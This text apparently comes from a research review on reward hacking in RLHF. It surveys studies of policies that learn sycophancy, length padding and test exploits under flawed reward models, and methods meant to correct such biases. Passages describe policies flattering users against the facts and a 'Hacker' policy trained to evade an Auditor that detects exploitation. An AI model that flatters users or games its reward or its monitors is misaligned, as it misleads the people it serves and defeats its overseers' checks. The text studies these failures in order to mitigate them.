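*Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) summarises the best-known early work on sycophancy, in which Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that five leading AI assistants were consistently sycophantic across varied writing tasks. They also found that people comparing answers tended to prefer those that matched the user's views over accurate ones. Because this preference data and the finished assistants show the same tendency, the data is a plausible cause. Testing whether optimisation produces the behaviour requires measuring a policy before and after training.

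Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained a reward model on comparisons of helpful and harmless replies and ran PPO against it with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their sycophancy test checks whether a policy keeps a correct answer when the user disagrees. The policies failed this test 33% to 36% of the time before training and 66% to 72% afterwards. The first version of the paper, which covers only Llama-2-7B, also tracked factual accuracy as judged by GPT-4. Accuracy began to fall around step 4,000 while the reward kept rising. The policy learned a behaviour unrelated to formatting, and the true quality of its answers fell at the same time.

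A reward model that favors agreement does not always make the policy more sycophantic. The audit by Fein and colleagues found some preference for agreement in the reward model that Lamparth and colleagues used in their length-penalty experiment, but training without the penalty did not increase the policy's sycophancy.

Beigi and colleagues also tested ODIN, a length correction, on the sycophancy task. Policies trained with ODIN's reward failed the test 47% to 52% of the time, well below the rate for ordinary PPO but 14 to 16 points above the rate for untrained policies. In this case, correcting for length did not shift optimisation towards flattery, but the policies still learned to flatter. Part of the improvement over ordinary PPO probably came from weaker optimisation overall. Helpfulness scores also fell, from 77–80 to 64–67, and a stronger KL penalty, which targets no particular feature,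 reduced sycophancy to 52–58%.

Another approach subtracts a measure of agreement from the reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites an experiment in which this made the answers selected by best-of-N less sycophantic. It also derives the smallest change to the optimal policy that keeps it from agreeing more than the reference policy does. The method needs a reliable detector of agreement during training. The experiment is weak evidence about what causes sycophancy, since penalizing agreement would reduce it even if the original reward were neutral toward agreement.

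Evidence from deployed systems is more limited. In spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after a public backlash against it as "overly sycophantic" (*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, 2025). The backlash shows that flattery can reach a widely used product, but identifying which part of training was responsible would require comparing the same model trained with and without the suspected reward signal. The behaviour was also not entirely new. In the same study, researchers found posts on which an earlier version of GPT-4o sided with a person whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong.

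### Whether length and flattery rise together

If flattery makes answers longer, a length correction might also reduce flattery. Beigi and colleagues make the strongest claim that the two are linked. They trained a policy, the Hacker, to earn high reward while evading the Auditor, a classifier meant to detect exploitation from the reward model's activations. The first version of their paper plots these activations for exploitative answers. Sycophantic and overlong answers fell in nearly the same region, and exploits of programming tests were close by but separate.

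The plot uses t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two while trying to keep neighbouring points together, but does not reliably preserve distances. The two overlapping groups are also both ordinary prose, while the third is code. The Auditor's results are firmer evidence. When trained on sycophancy, it detected length exploits with an AUROC of 0.77, close to the 0.79 it reached when trained on length itself, but its AUROC on code was only 0.58. A simpler possible explanation is that the Auditor partly learned to recognise the Hacker's prose, since the genuine answers came from the preference data and the exploitative ones from the Hacker.

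They also trained the Hacker on one task and measured exploitation on all three. The table gives exploitation rates in per cent.

| Trained on | Sycophancy | Length | Programming tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.2 | 8.1 | 4.2 |
| Sycophancy | 72.4 | 35.2 | 28.3 |
| Length | 41.8 | 52.3 | 22.6 |
| Programming tests | 58.7 | 31.4 | 61.3 |

Training on sycophancy raised length exploitation by 27 points, as expected if the two share a mechanism. But training on length raised sycophancy by only 5.6 points, while training on programming tests, supposedly less closely related to sycophancy, raised it by 22.5. Every kind of training increased every kind of exploitation, which looks more like a general effect of optimising hard against a flawed reward than a special link between length and sycophancy. The runs also optimised complete reward models, so a policy in the length task may have earned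 reward for other features too.

Studies of finished models disagree on whether flattering answers are longer. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Other users had blamed the poster in each case, and a language model labelled which answers took the poster's side. Those answers were 124.5 characters (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0), or about 20 words, shorter than the others after controlling for the model and the prompt. When the models gave a separate yes-or-no verdict, the difference shrank to 15 characters and was no longer reliable.

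*The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that longer answers scored as more sycophantic overall in a sample of 1,200 from Google's Gemini models, though the rank correlation was weak (0.178). The correlation was above 0.5 when the user claimed authority or proposed something unethical, but it was −0.163 when the user sought praise, because the most flattering answers in that case were short and effusive. The results do not show whether long answers contain more flattery or the judges give them higher sycophancy scores because of their length, but a judge biased only by length should have produced a positive correlation in all of these situations.

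The two studies are compatible if the relation between length and sycophancy depends on the kind of sycophancy. Telling people they did nothing wrong takes less explanation than telling them why they were wrong, while deferring to a supposed expert may involve a long justification. A length penalty would then favour sycophancy in the first situation and discourage it in the second. Its effect on a policy would depend on the mix of prompts, and a test that averages over all of them could miss both changes. This may be one reason Lamparth and colleagues found no clear change in sycophancy after their length penalty, although they tested only answers to factual questions that a user had challenged.

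## Correcting many features: retraining, running penalties and general methods

A developer who finds that a length-corrected reward model still favours flattery can correct for flattery too, and then for any other biases they find. This works only if the corrections don't weaken one another and eventually cover the biases that the model being trained learns to exploit. Some methods are designed to work without a list of known biases.

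### Correcting several known features

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, tested two corrections together. Their method trains a small classifier alongside the reward model. For length, the classifier tries to tell from the reward model's internal activations which of two answers is longer. The reward model then minimises

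comparison loss + λ × I(activations; which answer is longer)

Here I is an estimate of mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another and is zero when the two are independent. Unlike a linear correlation, it also detects nonlinear relations. Correcting for a second feature requires a second classifier and a second term.

Li and colleagues created a second bias by inserting "Yes, you are right." into 40% or 80% of the training data. They put it in the preferred answer in 70% of those cases. They then trained reward models with no correction, one correction or both.

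| Measure | Data with the phrase | No correction | This feature only | Both features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between score and length | 40% | 0.481 | 0.424 | 0.445 |
| Correlation between score and length | 80% | 0.467 | 0.408 | 0.424 |
| Accuracy when the worse answer has the phrase | 40% | 82.6% | 88.6% | 84.4% |
| Accuracy when the worse answer has the phrase | 80% | 79.7% | 86.2% | 85.1% |

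Correcting both features was better than correcting neither, but each correction had less effect than it did alone. Accuracy on RM-Bench, the benchmark of paired answers with varying style, was highest with both corrections. Li and colleagues also had a reward model trained on the same contaminated data and corrected only for length, but they don't report how it handled the phrase. That result would have shown whether removing one bias made the reward model rely more on the other.

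Policy training used only the length correction. With PPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average score over nine benchmarks rose from 62.8 to 66.2, though about three quarters of the gain came from TriviaQA.

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, corrected for five features at once: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and overlap with the words of the prompt. They found the neurons whose activity tracked each feature most closely, fewer than 2% of the total, and fixed them at their median values. They then used the corrected scores to label pairs for DPO and compared the resulting policies with those from a plain length penalty. Each cell gives the win rate (%) with the original scores, the length penalty and the five-feature correction, in that order.

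| Policy and reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, GRM | 37.5 / 44.5 / 41.9 | 47.5 / 40.2 / 50.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, FsfairX | 37.8 / 44.0 / 39.5 | 49.7 / 46.9 / 51.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GRM | 58.8 / 61.5 / 59.2 | 57.2 / 50.0 / 56.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B, FsfairX | 55.3 / 61.0 / 57.8 | 58.6 / 54.6 / 60.5 |

The five-feature correction did better than the length penalty in every row before the judge's verdicts were adjusted for length, but worse in every row afterward. It barely changed the length of the answers, so it may have removed less length bias than the penalty did. With the five-feature correction, accuracy also fell by about a point for both reward models on pairs where the better answer had fewer paragraphs, although paragraph breaks were among its targets. Shinoda and colleagues suspect that the corrections for individual features interfered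 with one another, but a difference this small could also be chance.

A fixed list may include features that hardly matter for the answers at hand. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, therefore choose corrections separately for each dataset. They start from a predefined list of attributes, such as length, confidence and sycophancy, and find a direction C in the reward model's activations for each. If w is the weight vector of the final layer, the correction replaces it with

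w′ = w − λ × (w · C / C · C) × C

This method resembles the probe repair of Fein and colleagues, applied to the final layer. For a new dataset, it ranks the attributes by how strongly the scores vary with them and by how much correcting each one would change the scores. The ranking requires no human preference data.

Across five reward models, applying only the top-ranked correction raised average accuracy on three bias benchmarks by 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points. Combining several corrections raised it by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points. Most of the gain came from one well-chosen correction, although the chosen attribute could differ between datasets.

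The ranking measures how much the reward model depends on an attribute, not whether it should. On a dataset where longer answers are better, the method could therefore remove a useful preference. Two of the benchmarks would not reveal this, because they consist of pairs in which the worse answer has the more attractive style. Testing only on such pairs can mislead. When Shinoda and colleagues applied Huang and colleagues' length calibration to FsfairX, accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs rose from 49.8% to 80.1%, but on easy pairs, where the better answer also has the more attractive style, it fell from 88.4% to 59.6%. Overall accuracy did not change.

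Liu and colleagues also used one edited reward model for best-of-N selection and GRPO. In ratings by Claude Sonnet 5, the answers were less verbose and less sycophantic, and their quality was comparable.

### Penalties written during training

A list written in advance can include only the features someone thought of. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, let the list grow as the policy changes. Their method, Dynalize, trains the policy on

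r(x, y) = reward model's score − λ × number of active penalties that y triggers

with λ = 0.5. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a lead of half a point corresponds to a 62% chance of winning a comparison. A habit that earns more than that would still pay after the penalty.

Training starts with no penalties. Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent answers, two to each of 16 prompts, along with their scores. It looks for flaws in the answers that beat the average for their prompt, since training reinforces these answers, and describes each flaw in a sentence or two. A flaw becomes a new penalty only if it appears in answers to at least two prompts and no active penalty covers it. At most one penalty is added at a time. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then checks every answer against the whole list of penalties. A penalty is removed when the sampled answers no longer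 trigger it.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on each of two tasks. In clinical counselling, the model wrote the next reply in a conversation with a patient, and a reward model trained on psychologists' preferences scored the reply. In creative writing, it wrote short stories, and a public reward model trained on human comparisons scored them. They used separate benchmarks as proxies for true quality. MindEval rates simulated counselling conversations from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench Creative Writing rates stories from 0 to 100.

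| Measure | Counselling, reward model alone | Counselling, Dynalize | Writing, reward model alone | Writing, Dynalize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best checkpoint | 3.69 | 3.92 | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Average, steps 150–200 | 3.39 | 3.84 | 56.0 | 60.8 |
| Step 200 | 3.37 | 3.80 | 54.8 | 60.5 |
| Reward model's score, steps 150–200 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 12.19 | 10.93 |

With the reward model alone, the reward score kept rising while quality rose and then fell. With Dynalize, quality peaked higher and then fell by about 60% less. The higher peak matters because stopping the ordinary run early could have avoided its decline but could not have raised quality above 3.69 or 58.9. Quality still fell slightly with Dynalize, although some drop from the best of several noisy measurements is expected.

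### Habits nobody would have listed

Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. Under Dynalize, it grew the same way until a penalty for such openings took effect. A reader comparing two replies would have little reason to mark one down for starting with "Okay", because the opening is harmless on its own and becomes a problem only when many replies share it.

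In creative writing, almost every story from the unpenalised policy contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A developer would probably not have put that on a list of likely biases. Habits also spread to the reasoning the model wrote before its stories, even though the reward model never scored that reasoning. The share of reasoning texts that named r/WritingPrompts, the forum the prompts came from, rose from 1% to 59%.

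The counselling run produced 20 penalties, the last at step 187, so the list was still growing when training stopped. Baldo and colleagues checked the final replies of the penalised and unpenalised policies for all 20 habits. Over 90% of the unpenalised policy's replies showed at least one habit, and its replies averaged more than four, compared with fewer than two under Dynalize. Some difference was inevitable, because Dynalize had trained its policy to avoid these habits, as scored by the same judge.

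According to 12 of the 20 descriptions, the habit makes the reply longer, for example by restating the patient's words or explaining why an exercise works. GLM 5.2's instructions had named "length inflation" as a typical pattern, which may have influenced what it found. Baldo and colleagues did not train a policy with an ordinary length penalty, so it is unknown how much of the improvement correcting length alone would have achieved.

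About half of the improvement in counselling came from one of MindEval's five criteria, which rates whether replies sound natural rather than repetitive or templated. The score on that criterion rose from 2.52 to 3.66, while the score for clinical accuracy rose only from 3.54 to 3.73. The penalties improved style most, but the smaller gains on the other criteria suggest that they did more than improve style.

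Two of the penalties were for hedging. One applied to disclaimers before an observation and the other to qualified questions. Penalising hedges could make the policy sound too confident, as the length penalty may have done in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, but Baldo and colleagues did not measure how confident the replies were.

GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties, simulated the patients and graded the conversations, so it could have favoured the policy trained on its own criticisms. Two other language models graded the same conversations and found similar or larger gaps (0.46 and 0.64 points, compared with 0.45). No human raters took part, and the counselling comparison used one run of each kind. Four of the five researchers work at Sword Health, a health-care company, and the counselling data and reward model are private. The creative-writing result is easier to check because its prompts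 and reward model are public.

### Retraining on the discovered habits

Once Dynalize has identified the habits, a developer could retrain the reward model to stop favouring them. Baldo and colleagues tried this for counselling. They chose preferred replies from those generated during training, taking only replies that triggered no penalty and scored in the top quarter under the original reward model. They paired each with a reply to the same prompt that triggered at least one penalty. They then added the resulting pairs, about 15,000, to the roughly 30,000 original comparisons and trained a new reward model.

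The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one on the test set (78.61%, up from 78.48%). Training a policy on its scores alone again made MindEval scores rise and then fall while the reward kept increasing. Adding Dynalize again gave better results than using the new reward model's scores alone.

This is the most direct test of whether correcting a longer list of biases is enough. The new pairs made up a third of the training data and came from habits that a policy had exploited, but quality declined anyway. The retraining may have removed the old biases, leaving the policy to find others, or it may have failed to remove them. Baldo and colleagues do not report how often the new reward model preferred replies with the 20 old habits, and the accuracy figures don't show which explanation is right.

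They favour the first explanation because the 15 penalties that Dynalize wrote with the new reward model were "mostly different" from the earlier ones. But at least six of the 15 have a close counterpart among the earlier penalties, so the retraining probably left some of the original biases in place. "Stacked multi-part questions" appears under the same name on both lists, and both include restating the patient's words before a question, offering a menu of possible answers and explaining the clinical rationale at length.

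Some of the differences may also come from chance, because GLM 5.2 is given only small samples of answers and can describe the same flaw in several ways. In another run, Baldo and colleagues trained a policy on conversations of up to four replies and found 13 penalties, only some of which matched the first list. They did not repeat the original single-reply run, so their results don't show how much two lists differ when the reward model stays the same.

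One of the new habits does look like a result of the retraining. Dynalize wrote a penalty for excessive brevity, such as ending a conversation with only "Night." The first list had nothing similar, and most of its entries described padding. The new comparisons had trained the reward model to favor replies without that padding, and very short replies are an easy way to avoid it. The brevity could therefore be an overcorrection, though there are no figures for how common such replies were.

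The way Baldo and colleagues chose the preferred replies may have preserved other biases. A preferred reply had to score well under the original reward model, but a rejected reply did not have to. Any unlisted feature that the original model rewarded was therefore probably more common among the preferred replies, so the new model could learn to reward it too. Using human judgement to choose the preferred replies would avoid this. The experiment tested one recipe on one private reward model, so better retraining might still work.

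### Data that makes shortcuts fail

The strongest reply to these results is that correcting named features is the wrong approach. If a reward model learned only what makes answers good, nobody would need to know which shortcuts it might otherwise have learned.

One way to correct many features is to change the training data. RRM, a method from 2024, adds comparisons meant to remove features that raise an answer's score whatever the prompt. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls these features "context-free artifacts". The random pairing that Singhal and colleagues tried in 2023 uses the same principle. A polished answer to the wrong question isn't useful, so comparisons that reject it teach the reward model that polish is not enough. The approach should work less well for flattery, because agreement depends on what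 the user said. An answer written for someone else will usually not agree with this user, so a reward model can still use agreement to recognise the answer that matches the prompt.

To compare BiasReducer with a method that doesn't require anyone to choose which attributes to correct, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their five reward models with a version of RRM. Average accuracy on the three bias benchmarks rose by 4.2, 4.8 and 4.6 points, less than with BiasReducer, and one model got slightly worse on one benchmark. The paper reports these results only for fixed pairs.

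Crome (2025) belongs to the same family but uses counterfactual data, made by rewriting answers with a model, to separate quality from style. Rewrites allow finer control than random pairs because they can change an answer's style while keeping its content. The method therefore depends on whether the rewriting model can change one without changing the other.

### Limiting what the score can use

InfoRM, which Miao and colleagues published in 2024, restricts the information that reaches the final score. It compresses the reward model's activations h into a smaller, noisy representation z and trains the model to maximise

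I(z; preference) − β × I(h; z)

The first term rewards information that helps predict the annotators' choices, and the second penalizes all the information that z retains. Keeping a feature unrelated to those choices adds to the penalty without improving prediction, so the model should discard it. But length helps predict the choices in most preference data, so the model may keep it despite the penalty. Li and colleagues similarly object that InfoRM cannot guarantee the removal of any particular bias.

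InfoRM's results have been uneven. In Yang and colleagues' test on dialogue data with a planted opening phrase, its accuracy fell by 4.0 points, compared with 11.4 for an ordinary reward model. It did worse when used to train policies. In Li and colleagues' PPO runs, neither of two policies improved on its average benchmark score. In Yang and colleagues' mathematics runs, average accuracy fell from 66.9% to 48.0%. Many solutions broke off or left out the required format for the final answer, so some of the drop may come from answers the grader could not read. Both groups were testing InfoRM as a competitor to their own methods, although Yang and colleagues used its recommended settings.

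Yang and colleagues' own method, CausalRM, extends InfoRM by splitting the compressed representation in two. The final score depends only on the first part, called causal, which has 128 dimensions. The second, non-causal part has 512. Training adds two requirements:

1. A decoder must be able to reconstruct the original activations from both parts together, so information that the score doesn't need has somewhere to go.
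2. A small network tries to predict the annotators' choices from the non-causal part, and the reward model learns to make it fail. This should move everything relevant to preference into the causal part.

If annotators usually chose longer answers, length predicts their choices, so the second requirement makes training push length out of the non-causal part. Length then ends up in the part that determines the score, unless the compression removes it. The method sorts features by whether they predict the annotators' choices, which doesn't separate good reasons from spurious ones.

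CausalRM still did well on a feature that predicted which answers were preferred. Yang and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. They call this a test of sycophancy, though the phrase doesn't agree with anything the user said. When they then added the phrase to test answers regardless of quality, CausalRM's accuracy was only 1.7 points lower than that of a version trained on clean data. Removing individual parts of the method made it less robust, but these tests don't show why the phrase had so little influence on the causal part.

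CausalRM's average score varied less with length than the two-headed ODIN's. However, this test compared solutions to different mathematics problems, while optimisation compares answers to the same problem.

The policy results are stronger evidence, because mathematics answers can be checked. The table gives the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter policy before and after PPO training on each reward model's scores. GoalRM uses a contrastive method to learn to distinguish preferred from rejected answers.

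| Reward model | GSM8K and MATH | Five other mathematics sets |
|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 66.9% | 80.0% |
| Ordinary | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| InfoRM | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| GoalRM | 72.5% | 88.5% |
| CausalRM | 74.0% | 89.6% |

On MATH alone, training with the ordinary reward model lowered accuracy from 53.3% to 50.1%, while CausalRM raised it to 56.1%. With CausalRM, reward and accuracy also rose together throughout the run. This is good evidence that a general method can improve true quality under optimisation, at least for one pass of PPO. GoalRM did nearly as well without the split representation, so the result does not establish that the split caused the improvement.

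In dialogue, with Qwen3-Max as judge, the policy trained with CausalRM won 54.8% of comparisons against one trained with an ordinary reward model and lost 12.1%. Yang and colleagues did not measure whether the policies wrote longer answers or used the planted phrase more often.

### What annotators have in common

Preference data alone may not reveal which features are spurious. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) work out what additional information would be enough. Their proof uses differences between annotators. Suppose one annotator rewards correctness, clarity and length, while another rewards correctness, clarity and flattery. A reward model based only on the features they share, correctness and clarity, would ignore both biases without anyone having named them.

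The proof requires each annotator's reward to be a linear function of the underlying features, with enough variation between annotators and between answers. It also requires that no spurious feature influences every annotator and that every good feature influences all of them, which may not hold in practice. If every annotator favours length, the method keeps it, and if one annotator doesn't care about clarity, the method drops clarity. Ng and colleagues say that both conditions are necessary, since a bias that everyone shares looks the same as a genuine reason to prefer an answer.

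Annotators in several datasets tend to prefer longer answers, but this does not show that every annotator has the bias. In theory, one annotator without it would be enough to identify it. Ng and colleagues tested only the easier case, in which the developer supplies a label for the spurious feature. They used small models and planted the sentence "Yes, you are right." as the spurious feature. Under the least favourable test conditions, their reward model was 63% accurate, compared with 47% for an ordinary one. They did not train any policies.

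Combining several reward models, known as an ensemble, runs into a similar problem. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reported in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. Suppose each model's error consists of a part s that all the models share and an independent part u. Averaging K models gives

variance of the error = Var(s) + Var(u) / K

If the shared and independent parts of the error variance are equally large, averaging five models cuts the variance by 40%, and no number of models can cut it by more than half. Averaging the three reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested for formatting might weaken the preferences about emojis, on which the models disagreed, but not the shared preference for bold text. Models trained on the same comparisons are especially likely to share errors.

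### Which methods were tested on policies

| Method | Must someone name the features? | Tests on fixed answers | Tests on policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-theoretic correction (Li and colleagues) | Yes | Length, formatting, planted phrase | PPO and DPO, for length only |
| Fixed neurons (Shinoda and colleagues) | Yes | Five style features | DPO |
| BiasReducer (Liu and colleagues) | Yes, but it chooses among them | Three bias benchmarks | Best-of-N and GRPO |
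| Dynalize (Baldo and colleagues) | No, a language model does so during training | None for the penalties | Reinforcement learning on two tasks |
| RRM, as Liu and colleagues tested it | No | Three bias benchmarks | None |
| InfoRM, as its competitors tested it | No | Length, planted phrases | PPO |
| CausalRM (Yang and colleagues) | No | Length, planted phrase | PPO |
| Shared features (Ng and colleagues) | Not in theory, but yes in the experiments | Planted phrase, link between topic and rating | None |

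Only the tests of Dynalize and BiasReducer measured spurious features other than length in the policies' answers, and they mainly covered features that the methods had penalised. The policies trained with CausalRM gave more correct answers, but they may also have learned habits that the tests did not measure, such as overusing "Okay" or "galactic".

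## When optimisation moves to another feature

Correcting one feature can change how much a policy shows another, even if the second feature earns as much reward as before. Few experiments have measured this effect, but Lamparth and colleagues derive it in a model simple enough to solve by hand. In that model, removing the reward for length can increase a second spurious feature, decrease it or leave it unchanged, depending on how the two features are related in the answers the language model already writes.

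### Three features and one correction

Suppose three numbers describe each answer: its length, its confidence and its quality. In the reference policy's answers, all three follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so a value of 1 is one standard deviation above that policy's average. The matrix Σ holds the correlations between them. True reward depends only on quality, but the reward model adds up all three:

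r = length + confidence + quality

The optimum of the KL-regularised objective multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β). For a normal distribution, this moves the mean and leaves the variances and correlations as they were. If c lists the reward model's weights, here (1, 1, 1), the new mean is

mean = Σc / β

With β = 1, a feature's mean is its own weight plus the weight of each other feature multiplied by the correlation between the two. Confidence can therefore rise because it is rewarded directly or because it tends to accompany another feature that is rewarded.

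We assume that confidence and quality are uncorrelated. Before the correction, average confidence is 1 plus its correlation with length. The correction subtracts length from the score, so the weights become (0, 1, 1) and average confidence becomes 1, whatever the correlation was. Average confidence therefore falls from 1.5 to 1 if the correlation is 0.5, stays at 1 if it is zero, and rises from 0.5 to 1 if it is −0.5.

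Length and confidence are plausibly negatively correlated, because hedges make an answer longer and less confident. Rewarding length then holds confidence down, and removing that reward lets confidence rise. This is consistent with the GRPO experiment, where stated confidence increased after a length penalty. Under the model, the penalty would have lowered confidence if the correlation were positive.

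Quality follows the same rule. If longer answers tend to be better, with a correlation of 0.3 between length and quality, the correction lowers quality from 1.3 to 1. Length itself adds nothing to true reward, but rewarding it had also favoured better answers. If the correlation is −0.3, the correction raises quality from 0.7 to 1.

Average length drops by exactly 1 in every case, but it does not always return to the reference policy's level. If length has a correlation of 0.5 with confidence and none with quality, the corrected policy's answers are still half a standard deviation longer than the reference policy's, because confident answers still earn reward and tend to be longer.

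At a fixed β, the weight on confidence is 1 both before and after the correction, and only the side effect of rewarding length disappears. Lamparth and colleagues describe such shifts as optimisation pressure redirected onto other features, which is misleading in this case.

The model also cannot reproduce quality rising and then falling as optimisation gets stronger. As β shrinks, all three means grow in proportion, so quality never peaks. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses a more flexible model that splits the reward into a true part and a spurious part, and the spurious part can dominate as the KL penalty weakens. The paper also gives an example in which RLHF makes acceptable answers rarer even though the reward looked predictive in training.

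### If the policy moves equally far either way

At a fixed β, a correction usually changes how far the policy moves from the reference policy. In the Gaussian model, the KL divergence is cᵀΣc / (2β²), which for three uncorrelated features and β = 1 is 1.5 before the correction and 1 after it. If a developer lowers β to about 0.82 to keep the divergence at 1.5, confidence and quality both rise from 1 to 1.22. This calculation extends the model and does not come from the paper.

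Here optimisation moves to the remaining features, which include quality. Because confidence is left uncorrected, part of the divergence comes from increasing confidence rather than quality. If confidence earned no reward either, the same divergence would raise quality to 1.73.

Best-of-N selection resembles this second case because N alone determines how strongly it selects. Training that divides rewards by their standard deviation, as many PPO and GRPO implementations do, also resembles it. In the Gaussian model, this division fixes the divergence at 1/(2β²) regardless of the weights.

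Whether a correction raises or lowers quality can depend on which of the two comparisons is used. When length and quality have a correlation of 0.3 and confidence is unrelated to both, the correction lowers quality from 1.3 to 1 at a fixed β but raises it slightly, to 1.34, at a fixed divergence. Removing length lowers quality in both comparisons only when the correlation is above about 0.37.

A correction can also make the policy move further from the reference policy at the same β. In an example from Lamparth and colleagues, length has half the weight of either confidence or quality, and its correlation is −0.6 with confidence and −0.4 with quality. The length reward had been cancelling part of the reward for the other two, so subtracting it increases the variance of the scores from 1.25 to 2. With β = 1, the divergence grows from about 0.63 to 1.

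### Success, overcorrection and substitution

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a policy optimised for the original score with one optimised for the corrected score. They check whether true quality changed and whether the average of any spurious feature other than the corrected one changed.

| True quality after the correction | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
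|---|---|---|
| Higher | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| The same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Lower | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

Measurements almost never match exactly in an experiment, so Lamparth and colleagues ignore changes within statistical error. They count a shift if even one feature falls outside its margin. With ten independent features, each tested at the 5% level, at least one would cross its margin by chance about 40% of the time. They accept the extra false alarms in order to miss fewer real shifts.

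A more serious problem is that the definition counts shifts in either direction. When length has a correlation of 0.5 with confidence and none with quality, the correction lowers confidence from 1.5 to 1 and leaves quality unchanged. The table lists this as neutral bias substitution, although most developers would be pleased that a length correction also made the policy less overconfident.

The definition gives a stranger result if the reward model puts no weight on confidence. With a correlation of −0.5, average confidence is −0.5 before the correction and 0 after it. This counts as a shift onto another feature even though the correction has returned confidence to the reference policy's level. A narrower definition would count a shift only if it moved the policy further from the reference policy in the direction the reward model favours.

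In the paper's own simulations, reward models were fitted to 100,000 comparisons each, and the outcome matched the predicted class in all eight settings. The second feature changed in five settings and fell in four of those, although the reward model favoured it.

Quality rose in the fifth setting, but there the supposed correction had increased the reward for length. Length contributed length + length² to the simulated reward. Lamparth and colleagues estimated the bias from answers that were on average 1.5 standard deviations shorter than the reference policy's, and in that range the reward falls as length grows. Removing this apparent bias against length added about 1.4 points of reward per standard deviation of length. By their formulas, the policy's answers became 0.7 standard deviations longer. Quality rose because it was positively correlated with length, so the result counts as a contaminated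 success.

When Lamparth and colleagues estimated the correction from answers centred on the reference policy's average length, the outcome was harmful substitution. The reward model and reference policy were the same as in the other setting. They use a separate term, audit-distribution sensitivity, for the problem that the outcome depends on the answers used to estimate the correction.

### Identical test results, four outcomes

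Lamparth and colleagues prove that, in general, a developer cannot determine the outcome from a fixed test set without training a policy. By their first theorem, for any β, there are four reference policies for which all results on the fixed test set are identical but the outcomes differ: successful mitigation, contaminated success, bias substitution and overcorrection.

The proof changes only the reference policy and keeps the test set, the reward model, the correction and the true reward fixed. In the Gaussian model, a regression on any sufficiently varied test set recovers the weights (1, 1, 1), so the correction always subtracts length. Any measurement on the test set therefore gives the same result in all four cases. The outcomes differ because length correlates differently with the other features in each reference policy's answers. The table gives one example of all four outcomes, using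 invented correlations and β = 1.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Confidence, before → after | Quality, before → after | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 1 → 1 | 0.7 → 1 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.3 | 1.5 → 1 | 0.7 → 1 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 → 1 | 1.3 → 1 | Harmful bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.3 | 1 → 1 | 1.3 → 1 | Overcorrection |

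Better labels would not help, because the theorem holds even if the developer knows the true quality of every test answer. Measuring only the length of the policies' answers would not help either, since average length falls by 1 in every row.

The theorem assumes that training reaches the exact optimum. It also requires bounded rewards and features, which Lamparth and colleagues ensure by cutting off the normal distributions at large values. But the result depends mainly on being able to change the reference policy while keeping the same test set. Length and quality may be related differently in the reference policy's answers than in test answers written by other language models. The theorem therefore shows that no test score can guarantee that a correction works for every reference policy. It does not show how often real policies differ enough to change the outcome, or that test scores are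 uninformative about a particular policy.

The result is much weaker if the test answers come from the reference policy itself, because the four reference policies would then produce four different test sets. With enough scored answers to each prompt, a developer could even predict the outcome without training, by weighting each answer by exp(r/β) and averaging confidence and quality. Ranking accuracy alone would still not be enough, because it ignores the scale of the scores.

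This reweighting works only close to the reference policy. In the Gaussian model with uncorrelated features and β = 1, 10,000 weighted answers are about as informative as 500 ordinary ones. At β = 0.5, where the divergence is 6, about the same as for best-of-1,000 sampling, they are less informative than a single ordinary answer. A few extreme answers then carry nearly all the weight, so the developer would have to sample from an optimised policy instead.

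By the second theorem, knowing the averages of each listed spurious feature and of true quality under both optimised policies is enough to determine the correct class. This is close to a restatement of the definitions, since those averages define the classes. The theorem is useful in practice because it specifies what to measure, but its guarantee covers only the listed features. Averages can also hide opposite changes on different prompts.

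### The same problem in image classifiers

Researchers had already found a similar pattern in image classification. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov et al., 2022) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset in which a classifier has to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each image shows a car pasted onto an urban or rural background, with an added object such as a stop sign or a cow. In the training images, the background matches the type of car 95% of the time, and so does the object, independently of the background. A classifier can therefore label most of these images correctly without using the car itself.

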